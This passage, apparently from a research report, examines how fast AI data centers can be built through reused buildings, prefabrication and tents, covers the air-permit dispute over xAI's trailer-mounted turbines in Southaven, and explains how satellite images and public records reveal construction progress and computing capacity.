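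|---|---|---|---|
| Reused building | Most groundworks, shell | None | Fit-out, outdoor cooling equipment, power supply, testing |
| Prefabricated units | Much of the wiring and pipework on site | Assembly and first tests, during groundworks and shell | Groundworks, shell, connecting the units, power supply, testing |
| Tents | Permanent walls and roof | None, unless the units inside are also prefabricated | Groundworks, fit-out, power supply, testing |

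### Reusing buildings

According to Meta (2025), the company emptied five of its own working data centers and installed a single cluster of 129,000 H100 chips in them "in a matter of months". Meta gives no exact dates, but it is describing a project it has finished rather than making a sales forecast.

Reusing buildings was fast because they already had power and cooling, but the existing capacity also limited how many chips they could hold. Meta's larger cluster averaged about 26,000 chips per building. In late 2023, Meta had built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power available in one building. It therefore built the larger cluster by filling more buildings, and had to remove the computers already in them.

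Other companies have taken over a site mainly for its power connection. Microsoft built its Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, beside one of the country's largest substations. The Information reports that a utility built the substation for Foxconn, which then dropped its plan for a giant screen factory. Microsoft still had to construct the data center, so it saved time only on the power supply.

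Nebius is reusing a former Bridgestone tire plant in Béthune, France. Bontigui and colleagues expect this to avoid part of the shell work and permitting, but they give no completion time.

SoftBank's project in Lordstown, Ohio, is also in a former car plant, but it is a poor test of how fast a reused building can open because SoftBank is mainly using the plant to make parts for other sites. In September 2025, SoftBank announced that it had broken ground there on "an advanced data center design" that would operate in 2026. The Business Journal reported the same week that crews were converting the plant into a manufacturing center. According to a report relayed by LexisNexis, the factory is making portable, pre-assembled data centers and will include a small working one. The modules are for sites including Milam County, Texas, according to Parameter's *SoftBank Invests $3 Billion in Ohio Factory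 to Build OpenAI Data Centers*.

### Making power and cooling units in a factory

In a conventional build, most electricians and pipefitters can't start until the shell keeps out the weather. With prefabrication, a factory assembles the equipment while crews are still preparing the ground. It may mount the equipment on an open frame, called a skid, or enclose it in a room-sized module. Trucks deliver the finished units, cranes set them on their foundations, and workers connect them to the rest of the site.

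Prefabrication moves much of the work off the site. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional fit-out needs 12,000 hours of on-site labor per megawatt, compared with 4,500 when a factory does most of the work. But the developer has to settle the design early, because the factory can't start without it.

The time saved depends on how much of the building comes from a factory. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that building a fully modular 50 MW data center takes about 36 percent less time, a saving of roughly eight months. Prefabricating only the electrical and cooling equipment brings the total to about 17 months, while delivering the data center as complete blocks could bring it to about 12. These figures come from a model of a typical project rather than from measurements, but they are more useful than advertising.

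Vendors' figures are higher because most of them cover only part of the work.

| Source of the claim | Time saved | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv, SmartRun | Up to 85% | Overhead power distribution and enclosures around the racks |
| Schneider | 60% | Power and cooling modules |
| Vertiv, MegaMod | Up to 50% | Putting the module in place |
| Flex | Over 30% | Whole projects |
| Bontigui and colleagues | About 36% | Whole construction period, without permits |

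If installing overhead power distribution takes two months of a 22-month build, doing it 85 percent faster saves 1.7 months, or about 8 percent of the total. Some vendors also count build time from the start of the fit-out or from when the first steel goes up, which leaves out the groundworks.

Crusoe used about 672 factory-made wall panels for each building at Stargate Abilene. A supplier made them in under 40 days and crews installed 15 to 20 a day, so each building had a weatherproof shell in under eight weeks. The first building still took 483 days from land clearing to full operation, so most of the time went to other work.

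At its Cedar Rapids campus in Iowa, the developer QTS completed the steel frame about five months after groundbreaking and delivered the buildings for a 420 MW phase after about 11 months. Bontigui and colleagues report these as actual times, but the times don't include getting chips running.

Crusoe also makes complete data center units of about 1 MW each, called Spark. It installed four at a Redwood Materials site in Nevada and later announced an expansion to 24. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need around 100 of them, many more than Crusoe has shown it can install in one place.

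Amazon's figures are still targets. Its Project Houdini delivers sections of a server room with the racks, cabling and power distribution already installed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) reports, from internal documents obtained by Business Insider, that this could cut server installation from about 15 weeks to two or three, saving about three months. Amazon expected to have the system ready by August 2026, so the estimate came before any large-scale use. Bontigui and colleagues also report a target of about 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room.

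### Meta's tents in Ohio

A Meta spokesperson confirmed in July 2025 that crews were putting up tents at the Prometheus site in New Albany, according to Fast Company's *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers*. Each tent has waterproof fabric over an aluminum frame and covers about 125,000 square feet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he didn't want to spend four years on concrete buildings.

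Epoch AI's satellite record gives dates for the first five tents in the northern part of the site.

| Date | Days since land clearing | Status of the first five northern tents |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2025 | 0 | Crews clearing land |
| October 14, 2025 | 135 | First roof complete |
| January 18, 2026 | 231 | All five roofs complete |
| August 31, 2026 | 456 | Tents look finished but have no power |
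| November 30, 2026 | 547 | Projected start, once the gas plant is running |

The roofs were ready in under eight months, but the wait for the gas plant pushes the projected start to 18 months.

Four of the six tents farther south were already running by August 31, when infrared video showed heat coming from their roof vents. About 69 percent of the turbine capacity at the neighboring gas plant was in use. That is close to the share of tents running, which suggests that Meta was starting them as power became available.

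These southern tents probably took 10 to 14 months to go from early construction to operation, or somewhat more if work began well before July 2025. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), another SemiAnalysis article, showed tents under construction in images from early July 2025. Crews had only just begun clearing the northern site, so the images probably show the southern group. Epoch AI found those tents structurally complete but not operating on May 18, 2026, and four of them running on August 31.

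Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase of the AI Boom* reports that the tents halved construction time from the two to three years needed for the first five permanent buildings. The southern tents fit that claim. But Cleanview also uses city permits to date the start of construction on five tents to between April and June 2026, several months after Epoch AI saw five finished roofs in satellite images of the north. Permits from 2025 would fit the images better.

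Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* says the tents take three months to build, a claim that also seems to be based on Cleanview's 2026 date. Three months may be about right for the structure alone. Epoch AI first noted a second group of northern tents on March 12, 2026, and most of them had roofs by May 18. But most of that group is still waiting for the power plant due in mid-2028.

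### A worked example

Suppose a developer already has the permits and chips for a 50 MW data center. Groundworks take 5 months, the shell 3.5, a conventional fit-out 9 and testing 4.5, all within the ranges above. Assume that prefabricated units reduce the fit-out to 3 months, and that an existing building needs 2 months of clearing and alterations instead of groundworks and a shell. Each step starts when the previous one ends.

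| Step (months) | New building, in sequence | New building, prefabricated units | Reused building | Reused building, prefabricated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundworks or alterations | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Shell | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit-out | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Testing | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Building ready** | **22** | **16** | **15.5** | **9.5** |

Prefabricated units and a reused building save about the same amount of time, and a developer can combine them because they shorten different steps. The first chips can run only when the building, the power and the chips are all ready. The next table shows how long that takes from the start of site work with each of three power supplies.

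| Power supply | New building, in sequence | New building, prefabricated units | Reused building | Reused building, prefabricated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection after 48 months | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Newly ordered turbines, ready after 15 months | 22 | 16 | 15.5 | 15 |
| Available mobile turbines, ready after 3 months | 22 | 16 | 15.5 | 9.5 |

If the developer has to wait four years for a grid connection, the faster methods only let it start construction later and don't bring first operation forward. It could wait 38.5 months before starting work on an existing building and still have it ready in time, but it would have to start a conventional build within 26 months.

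With on-site generation, the faster methods do bring the opening forward, by up to 7 months if the turbines are newly ordered and 12.5 months if they are already available. Three months is a realistic time for installing mobile turbines. xAI began installing turbines in Southaven on August 1, 2025, according to Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI*, and the first Colossus 2 cluster was running by October 19, 79 days later.

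These dates assume that the prefabricated units arrive on time. If the developer orders them on the day work starts and they take 12 months, both versions that use them are ready after 19.5 months, so the reused building is no longer faster than the new one. To avoid the delay, the developer would have to order the units 3.5 months before starting a new building, or 10 months before starting work on an existing one.

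### What limits these methods

**Suitable buildings.** A rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs weighs about 1.4 tonnes and, according to Epoch AI, takes up about half a square meter. A factory floor on solid ground can usually carry that weight, but the upper floors of an ordinary office often can't. The building also needs land outside for cooling equipment and a large gas main or grid connection nearby. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer quoted by The Information, says the quickest way to get power is to find someone who has a connection but hasn't finished their project. The number of these sites is limited, and each can be taken over only once.

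Even a working data center may not be able to cool the newest chips. Meta's older buildings don't have liquid cooling, so when Meta installed 72 newer Nvidia GPUs in two racks that together draw about 140 kilowatts, it had to put four racks of cooling equipment beside them.

**Factory capacity.** Vertiv takes more than 12 months to deliver its modular systems, according to Bontigui and colleagues, and the largest manufacturers favor big projects. Prefabrication doesn't remove the shortage of electrical equipment, because the factory needs the same switchgear and transformers, which can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. QTS deals with this by stocking equipment before it has customers for it, in about 7 million square feet of warehouses.

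Transport can add delays. A Schneider power module of only 500 kilowatts weighs 50,000 pounds, and loads wider than about 16 feet can need a bridge review of one to three weeks in each state they cross.

**Reliability.** Faster construction can mean fewer backup systems. Patel and colleagues saw no backup generators at Meta's first tents and thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest days. Meta engineers writing for @Scale (2025), an engineering conference series, acknowledged that shorter build times mean accepting less reliability. In one case, an excavator damaged a power pole and Meta had to cut power to an entire data center. Some operators and contractors also told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had reliability problems, and repairing them on site can cancel out the time they saved.

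**Testing on site.** A factory can test each unit separately, but not how the units work with the site's own generators, batteries and grid connection. Bontigui and colleagues allow 3 to 8 months for testing on site, even with prefabricated units. Developers can save some of that time by testing the first units while later ones are still arriving. But Bontigui and colleagues say some projects that claim to finish in 6 to 9 months do so partly by cutting tests, which makes failures more likely once the site is running.

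## Air permits and local approvals

Money can speed up equipment and construction, but a large gas plant also needs permission to operate, which in the United States mainly means an air permit under the federal Clean Air Act. xAI's permit for a permanent power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, took about seven months, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). That is almost as long as xAI took to get the first Colossus 2 cluster running. xAI didn't wait for the permit, because Mississippi let it run trailer-mounted turbines without one. A federal court is now considering whether that was legal.

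### What an air permit requires

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on outdoor air pollution, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. State rules must be at least as strict as the federal minimum. Once the EPA approves these rules, they are enforceable under federal law, according to a court brief by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents xAI's opponents.

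In areas that meet the national air quality limits, a large new source of pollution needs a "Prevention of Significant Deterioration" permit before construction. The developer submits a list of its generators, calculates how much they could emit in a year, and models the effect on the surrounding air. It must also use the best available pollution controls. The state then publishes a draft permit and takes public comments before making a decision. The Clean Air Act gives it one year to decide after the application is complete.

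The type of air permit a plant needs depends on how much it could emit. Reuters cites a threshold of 100 short tons a year for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Using manufacturers' data for 30 of the Southaven turbines, Reuters estimated that they could emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at 80 percent of capacity. That is about 83 tons per turbine, so two would exceed the threshold. Smaller plants may need only a minor permit, for which states can set simpler procedures.

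The application and draft permit show the public how many generators a company plans to install, where they will be and how much they may emit. Mississippi's draft permit disclosed xAI's 41 permanent turbines before the state approved them. But the NAACP, a civil rights organization, complained in its comments that the draft left out 27 temporary turbines already at the site. Mississippi had exempted those turbines, so they never had a draft permit or comment period of their own.

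### Are trailer-mounted turbines exempt?

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) treats a turbine as a "mobile source" if it stays on its trailer and leaves within 12 months. State rules exempt mobile sources from the permits that stationary ones need. Opponents argue that dozens of turbines supplying one data center form a stationary power plant, even if they sit on trailers. In its lawsuit against xAI, the NAACP also argues that MDEQ has no authority to exempt a source that the Clean Air Act covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*.

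Federal rules contain a similar 12-month exemption, but it applies to piston engines. The EPA exempts portable piston engines from its standards for stationary engines because it regulates them as "nonroad engines", but it has no nonroad standards for turbines. Its definition of a nonroad engine also excludes any engine covered by the stationary standards, and those standards cover turbines mounted on vehicles.

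The EPA confirmed this reading in a rule published on January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It considered exempting temporary turbines from the stationary standards but decided against it because the turbines might then have had no emission limits.

The EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) created a category for small and medium turbines that spend up to 24 months at one site. These turbines may emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, while a heavily used medium turbine in permanent service has to meet a limit of 15. They also need much less testing. A site whose total emissions exceed the threshold still needs a permit.

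The rule also prevents operators from extending the 24-month limit by replacing one temporary turbine with another. A turbine that stays too long counts as non-temporary from its first day, so the operator can be liable for the whole period. Mississippi's 12-month limit, by contrast, applies to each turbine separately. The first units arrived in Southaven on August 1, 2025, and the last may stay until July 14, 2027, so the plant can run on temporary turbines for almost two years.

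The EPA may still change its position. Its January rule would exempt portable turbines only if the agency adopts nonroad standards for them. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* also describes this exemption as not yet available. Trinity represented xAI in its correspondence with Mississippi regulators, according to Reuters. If the EPA adopts the standards, portable turbines will no longer need permits before construction, according to the law firm Clark Hill. The EPA told Reuters in July that it was considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units.

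### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI first used temporary turbines without an air permit at Colossus 1 in Memphis. It applied to Shelby County for a permit for 15 permanent turbines in early 2025, but four months later two flights by the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 turbines at the site, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The center threatened to sue.

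The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, and the center soon appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). Musk had announced ten months before the permit was granted that the 100,000-chip cluster was online, so the permit process didn't delay the cluster. xAI did, however, remove 20 turbines.

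In a letter dated July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) accepted that the Southaven turbines would be mobile sources and asked xAI to limit their emissions. The first three turbines arrived three days later, and the first Colossus 2 cluster was running 82 days after the letter.

The permanent plant went through a longer process. According to Scientific American, the state held one public hearing, which more than 300 people attended, and every speaker opposed the plant. About three weeks later, on March 11, 2026, the state's permit board approved 41 turbines. If the process took seven months, it began around August 2025, when the temporary turbines were arriving.

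The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice represent them. NAACP (2026) described 27 turbines in its complaint, but the inventory attached to the later agreement shows that 37 had arrived by the filing date. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the main demands are that xAI stop running turbines without permits, install the best available controls and pay penalties.

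The requested penalty is $124,426 per day of violation. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power in June would have earned $26 million to $31 million a day, and the penalty would be less than half a percent of revenue. Even if the court counted each of 69 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $8.6 million a day. An order to stop the turbines would therefore cost xAI much more than the fines.

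On June 15, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and then to dismiss the lawsuit. The department argued in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that private groups can't enforce the Clean Air Act when the federal government objects, and that losing the turbines would harm national security because the military uses xAI's Grok model. Mississippi also opposed the lawsuit, citing damage to its economy.

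*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the Justice Department added that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin supported its motion. His support didn't reverse the position in the EPA's January rule on which turbines federal standards cover, because the motion mainly concerned who may enforce those standards.

On July 14, Reuters reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal air permits, about twice as many as the company had acknowledged. The figure came from emails between the state and xAI's consultants that Reuters obtained through a public records request. Fifty-seven were in Southaven, and Reuters couldn't locate the other two. The inventory attached to the agreement lists slightly more, with 60 in Southaven by June 10 and another nine between July 9 and July 15.

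### The agreement to remove the turbines

Mississippi signed the removal agreement on July 30, 2026, though some reports date it to August. It forbids xAI from bringing in more mobile turbines after July 15 and sets a retirement date for each of the 69 units. The table groups the units by deadline and totals their rated capacities.

| Deadline | Turbines | Rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 290 MW |
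| December 17, 2026 | 2 | 55 MW |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 | 231 MW |
| March 23–July 14, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 MW |

Thirteen of the turbines due to stop on December 31 may run past the original 12-month limit. Seven of them get more than four extra months, and the other six get about a month or less. The state said it allowed the extra time because construction of the permanent plant was late and these turbines had controls that could meet the permanent plant's emission limits.

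In the agreement, the state also uses the word "mobile" loosely. If xAI misses a required emissions test or report for a turbine, that turbine immediately stops being a mobile source and needs a stationary permit, even if it hasn't moved. In return, Mississippi agreed that xAI's use of the turbines hadn't violated the state's permit rules. Environmental groups objected that the deal would allow another year of "illegal air pollution", according to the Memphis Flyer.

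The schedule leaves most of the capacity in place until 2027. The 42 turbines in the last group can produce 1,200 MW, about as much as the planned permanent plant. At least 27 of the permanent plant's 41 turbines were under construction in July 2026. If that plant falls further behind, the new grid connection may cover part of the loss. Otherwise, xAI will have to reduce its computing or ask Mississippi for another extension.

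### The court's rulings so far

On October 19, 2026, federal district judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. She allowed the Justice Department to join the case but found that the Clean Air Act doesn't let the department dismiss a private group's lawsuit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. She also didn't consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

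On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she ruled the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved plan. She also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such lawsuits are unconstitutional.

The October 30 ruling came at a stage when a court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so it isn't a final judgment that xAI broke the law. But whether a trailer-mounted turbine is a mobile source is largely a question of law, so the ruling seriously weakens xAI's main defense. It also contradicts the interpretation Mississippi relied on for its 2025 letter and the removal agreement.

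The turbines can keep running for now. As of her October 30 ruling, Brown hadn't decided the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that could stop the turbines before the trial. On November 30, the government asked her for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

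The Trump administration has tried to speed up approvals. In January 2025, the president declared an energy emergency and made American dominance in AI a policy goal. In July 2025, he ordered agencies to issue federal permits faster for data centers that need more than 100 MW. These actions have a limited effect on air permits because states and counties issue most of them.

Developers normally can't start building a large pollution source until they have its air permit. EPA guidance from September 2025 could speed up projects by letting developers start on the parts that don't emit pollution before they have the permit. The EPA said it would change its regulations to match.

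Suppose a building takes 16 months and an air permit takes 7. If all construction has to wait for the permit, the site opens after 23 months. If the developer can start on the building while the state reviews the generators, the site can open after 16 months, provided the generators are ready within 9 months of approval. The risk is that the state will refuse the permit after the developer has paid for much of the building.

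xAI gained less from this change because its computers and most of its turbines are on separate sites. It could prepare the Memphis warehouse without waiting for approval of a power plant in Mississippi.

Large sources of pollution usually need an operating permit as well as a permit to build. In its January 2026 rule, the EPA also exempted small and medium turbines from operating permits if neither the turbines nor their site counts as a major source. A site with a few efficient turbines might qualify, but one with dozens like those in Southaven probably wouldn't.

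### Where approvals were fast and where they weren't

Reuters found that local authorities often approve off-grid power plants for data centers within weeks or months, without the years of studies and hearings that large grid-connected plants usually require. But approval times vary widely between places, and approvals other than the air permit can also delay a project.

| Project or place | Decision | Effect on the project |
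|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | County permit for 15 turbines, July 2025 | None on the start; the chips were already running |
| Colossus 2, temporary turbines in Southaven | State letter accepting use without a permit, July 2025 | First turbines arrived three days later |
| Colossus 2, permanent plant in Southaven | State permit after about seven months | Construction continued while temporary turbines supplied power |
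| On-site gas plants in Ohio | 45-day approval process | Short wait for approval, but equipment can still be late |
| Stargate campus, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | State blocked a gas pipeline | Cleanview expects the site to miss its 2027 opening |
| Nebius data center, Vineland, New Jersey | Difficulty getting an air permit for a 400 MW plant | Most deliveries of computing capacity depend on the plant |

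Fast approval doesn't guarantee fast power. In Ohio, Meta was still waiting in August 2026 for the gas plants that would power its northern tents at Prometheus.

Finishing the buildings sooner wouldn't help the New Mexico and New Jersey projects while they are missing an approval. Even the cleaner fuel cells planned for Doña Ana County can't run without the blocked pipeline.

Some governments have paused new data centers. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order making New York the first state to pause new large data centers. DeKalb County in Georgia extended its pause through September 30, and in August the Memphis city council gave initial approval to a temporary pause. But Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month pause that lawmakers had passed. Scientific American, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that at least 15 states have considered restrictions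 or pauses and that about half of the proposals have failed.

Officials sometimes know about a project before they can discuss it publicly. William Jerome, a member of Southaven's governing board, told Scientific American that he signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before xAI's project was announced. He later advised other towns to check their zoning rules before inviting such companies in.

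### How much depends on an authority's consent

The mobile-source exemption probably let Colossus 2 start operating two to seven months earlier. The table shows when the first cluster might have started if xAI had needed a permit before installing turbines. The dates are based on a seven-month wait for the permit and the same 79 days between the arrival of the first turbines and the cluster's start.

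| Approval | Installation could start | First cluster running |
|---|---|---|
| State letter, as happened | August 1, 2025 | October 19, 2025 |
| Permit application when xAI bought the warehouse, March 2025 | Early October 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| Permit application in August 2025, like the permanent plant | March 11, 2026 | Late May 2026 |

If the application had been filed in March 2025, the first cluster would have started about ten months after crews began clearing land, or about 15 months after if the filing had come in August. Both would still be fast compared with the usual wait for a grid connection. But a contested application could have taken longer than seven months, and Mississippi could have refused it.

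Authorities have the most control before the turbines start running. In July 2025, Mississippi could have required a permit without shutting anything down. A year later, stopping the turbines would have cut off most of the power to a data center that the company, the state and the federal government all said they needed. The lawsuit hasn't stopped the expansion. Another 32 turbines arrived in the three months after the NAACP filed it, and Brown didn't reject xAI's motion to dismiss until six and a half months after the filing.

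The authority also has to be willing to refuse. Mississippi knew about the temporary turbines before they arrived and chose not to require permits. An air regulator considers pollution, so even a strict one would have no reason to object to a large AI data center with clean enough generators. A government that wants to limit computing power would need separate legal authority.

Companies can also choose which authority to ask for a permit, as xAI did by generating most of Colossus 2's power in Mississippi. Residents across the state line in Tennessee live close enough to breathe the exhaust but have no say in Mississippi's permits.

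## What satellites and public records show during construction

Outsiders can follow a data center project through property records, utility filings and permits, which reveal parts of the plan, and through satellite images, which show how far construction has progressed. Research groups combine these sources to date the stages of a build and estimate how much computing the site can do.

### Signs of a build, in the order they usually appear

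The table below counts back from the day the first cluster or building started running. Its examples are Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Horinger, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, China. The Horinger dates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Sign | Who can see it | How early | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of land or a building | Seller, land registry, local press | 226 days at Colossus 2 | Someone controls the site |
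| Equipment orders | Suppliers, sometimes their investors | Often a year or more for new turbines or transformers | The buyer expects to need the equipment |
| Grid application | Utility, and the public if the utility discloses it | At least 5 months at Colossus 2 | How much power the developer wants, and where |
| Permits | Issuing authority, usually also the public | Weeks to years | Planned generators, buildings and owner |
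| Land clearing | Anyone with satellite images | 233 days at Colossus 2, 483 at Abilene, 612 at Horinger | Work has started |
| Finished roof | Anyone with satellite images | About 150 days, by Epoch AI's assumption | The size of the building |
| Cooling units | Anyone with sharp images | 58 days at Colossus 2, for the first 119 chillers | Roughly how much IT power the site can support |
| Generators | Neighbors, anyone with sharp images | 79 days at Colossus 2, for the first turbines | Roughly how much power the site can make |
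| Heat, moving fans and noise | Neighbors, anyone with suitable images | Once equipment is running | The site is operating |

Buying a warehouse proves little about the purpose of a site, because the buyer may plan to use it for storage. Equipment orders are more specific. SemiAnalysis traced xAI's turbine orders through Solaris, a publicly traded supplier. Such companies report major contracts to their investors, so outsiders can sometimes learn of an order before the machines reach a site, although the order may not identify the site.

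Grid applications are most useful to the utility, which receives the location and megawatts directly. Everyone else depends on what the utility or grid operator publishes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a 2024 list of new electricity demand by MISO, a US grid operator. Many of the entries are large data centers.

Permits can give outsiders the most detail about a plan. Even a data center on the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute. The application lists the generators and may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup to cover peak demand, so the generators' total capacity can indicate the site's size. But Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that.

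Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, which the permits alone wouldn't have shown.

Satellite images become useful once crews reach the site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters across, so one of Meta's 125,000-square-foot tents covers about 116 pixels. Cleared land and new roofs are easy to spot, but a cooling unit is not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars.

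The same report lists the visible stages as site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Images of the foundations may even show where the rows of racks will go, which the roof later hides.

Companies sometimes announce one of these stages in a way that sounds like completion. Crusoe said it had "topped off" the eighth building at Abilene, but The Information points out that this meant only that its structural frame was up.

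From above, an unfinished data center can look like a warehouse. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse, while cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together suggest a data center. Substations are harder to recognize in some countries, such as China, where they are often inside a rectangular building with only the cables visible.

It is also hard to tell whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looks for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade shows up in several places. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw vapor over Building 1 but none over Building 4, which still had a crane above it, so it counted only Building 1 as running. By May, Building 4 had moving fans and cars parked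 outside.

Infrared images can show heat directly, as they did at Meta's tents in Ohio. On March 30, 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, an infrared satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects its images to be sharp enough to show heat from buildings and cooling equipment, but hasn't tested this on data centers.

People near a data center can tell from its noise that machines are running, but not how many chips they serve. Taipei Times (2026) describes a low, permanent hum from a Huawei data center in Guizhou, in southwestern China.

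### How precisely images can date a build

Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days, unless clouds cover the site. High-resolution images come much less regularly. Epoch's Colossus 2 page lists five through June 23, 2026, almost 16 months after land clearing began.

These gaps matter at a site that grows quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Colossus 2 rises from 239 MW in its January 13, 2026 entry to 490 MW in its April 6 entry. The second cluster could have started at any time in those 83 days. Company statements can narrow the range, but some companies call a site "operational" when it has power and others when its computers are running.

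When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. Crews use that time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI delays its estimated start date until it sees the equipment.

Five months is short compared with the 10 to 19 months that Bontigui and colleagues allow for fit-out and testing. Crews can start fitting out one part of a large building while others are still roofing the rest, which may explain some of the difference. But the actual delay varies a lot:

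| Building | Structure or roof complete | Later status | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Building 1 | By February 24, 2025 | Running on June 11, 2025 | 107 |
| Horinger, Building 4 | February 24, 2025, except some cooling towers | Running on May 12, 2026 | 442 |
| Prometheus, first five northern tents | January 18, 2026 | Still without power on August 31, 2026 | More than 225 |

These are the dates of the images, so the true intervals could be shorter or longer. The intervals for the two Horinger buildings still differ by almost a year, although both buildings are on the same campus and belong to the same company. A finished roof is therefore a warning that a site may open within months, but a poor basis for predicting the opening date.

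### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI starts with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or a social media post, then looks for the exact site. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large, freshly cleared area, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. It also finds sites by accident. While studying Prometheus, it noticed new Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park.

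A data center's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw, because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat that the site must remove. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans' diameter and the units' floor area. It then estimates each unit's cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

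At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The usual industry conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, so the permitted flow corresponds to about 212 MW, which is within 1 percent of the model's figure.

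Epoch AI then converts cooling capacity to power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak overhead factor

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Epoch AI usually uses a peak overhead factor of 1.2 or 1.4, unless the evidence for a site supports another value.

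To get from power to computing capacity, Epoch AI needs to know which chips are inside. If the operator hasn't disclosed them, it infers the likely type from estimates of which chips each company owns, and assumes that chips start running one quarter after their sale. It can then estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other parts of the servers and the equipment that connects them. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to include both. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip draws 700 watts. With the overheads, each chip accounts for 1,218 watts, so the site can run about 82,000 chips. If each chip has 76 percent of an H100's peak performance, the site has about 62,000 H100-equivalents.

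Epoch AI can also start its estimates from the number of chips. For the first Colossus 2 cluster, it took the 210 MW of server power in SpaceX's filing and added 14 percent for other IT equipment to get 239 MW. Each of the 110,000 chips counts as about 2.53 H100s, so the cluster has about 278,000 H100-equivalents.

Finally, Epoch AI compares the result with other evidence. It had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. The estimates included company statements and its own cooling and chip models. If they had disagreed by much more, Epoch AI would have had to find out which one was wrong.

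### How large the errors can be

A cooling unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it, including the speed of its fans, which an ordinary satellite image doesn't show. Product specifications suggest that the actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate.

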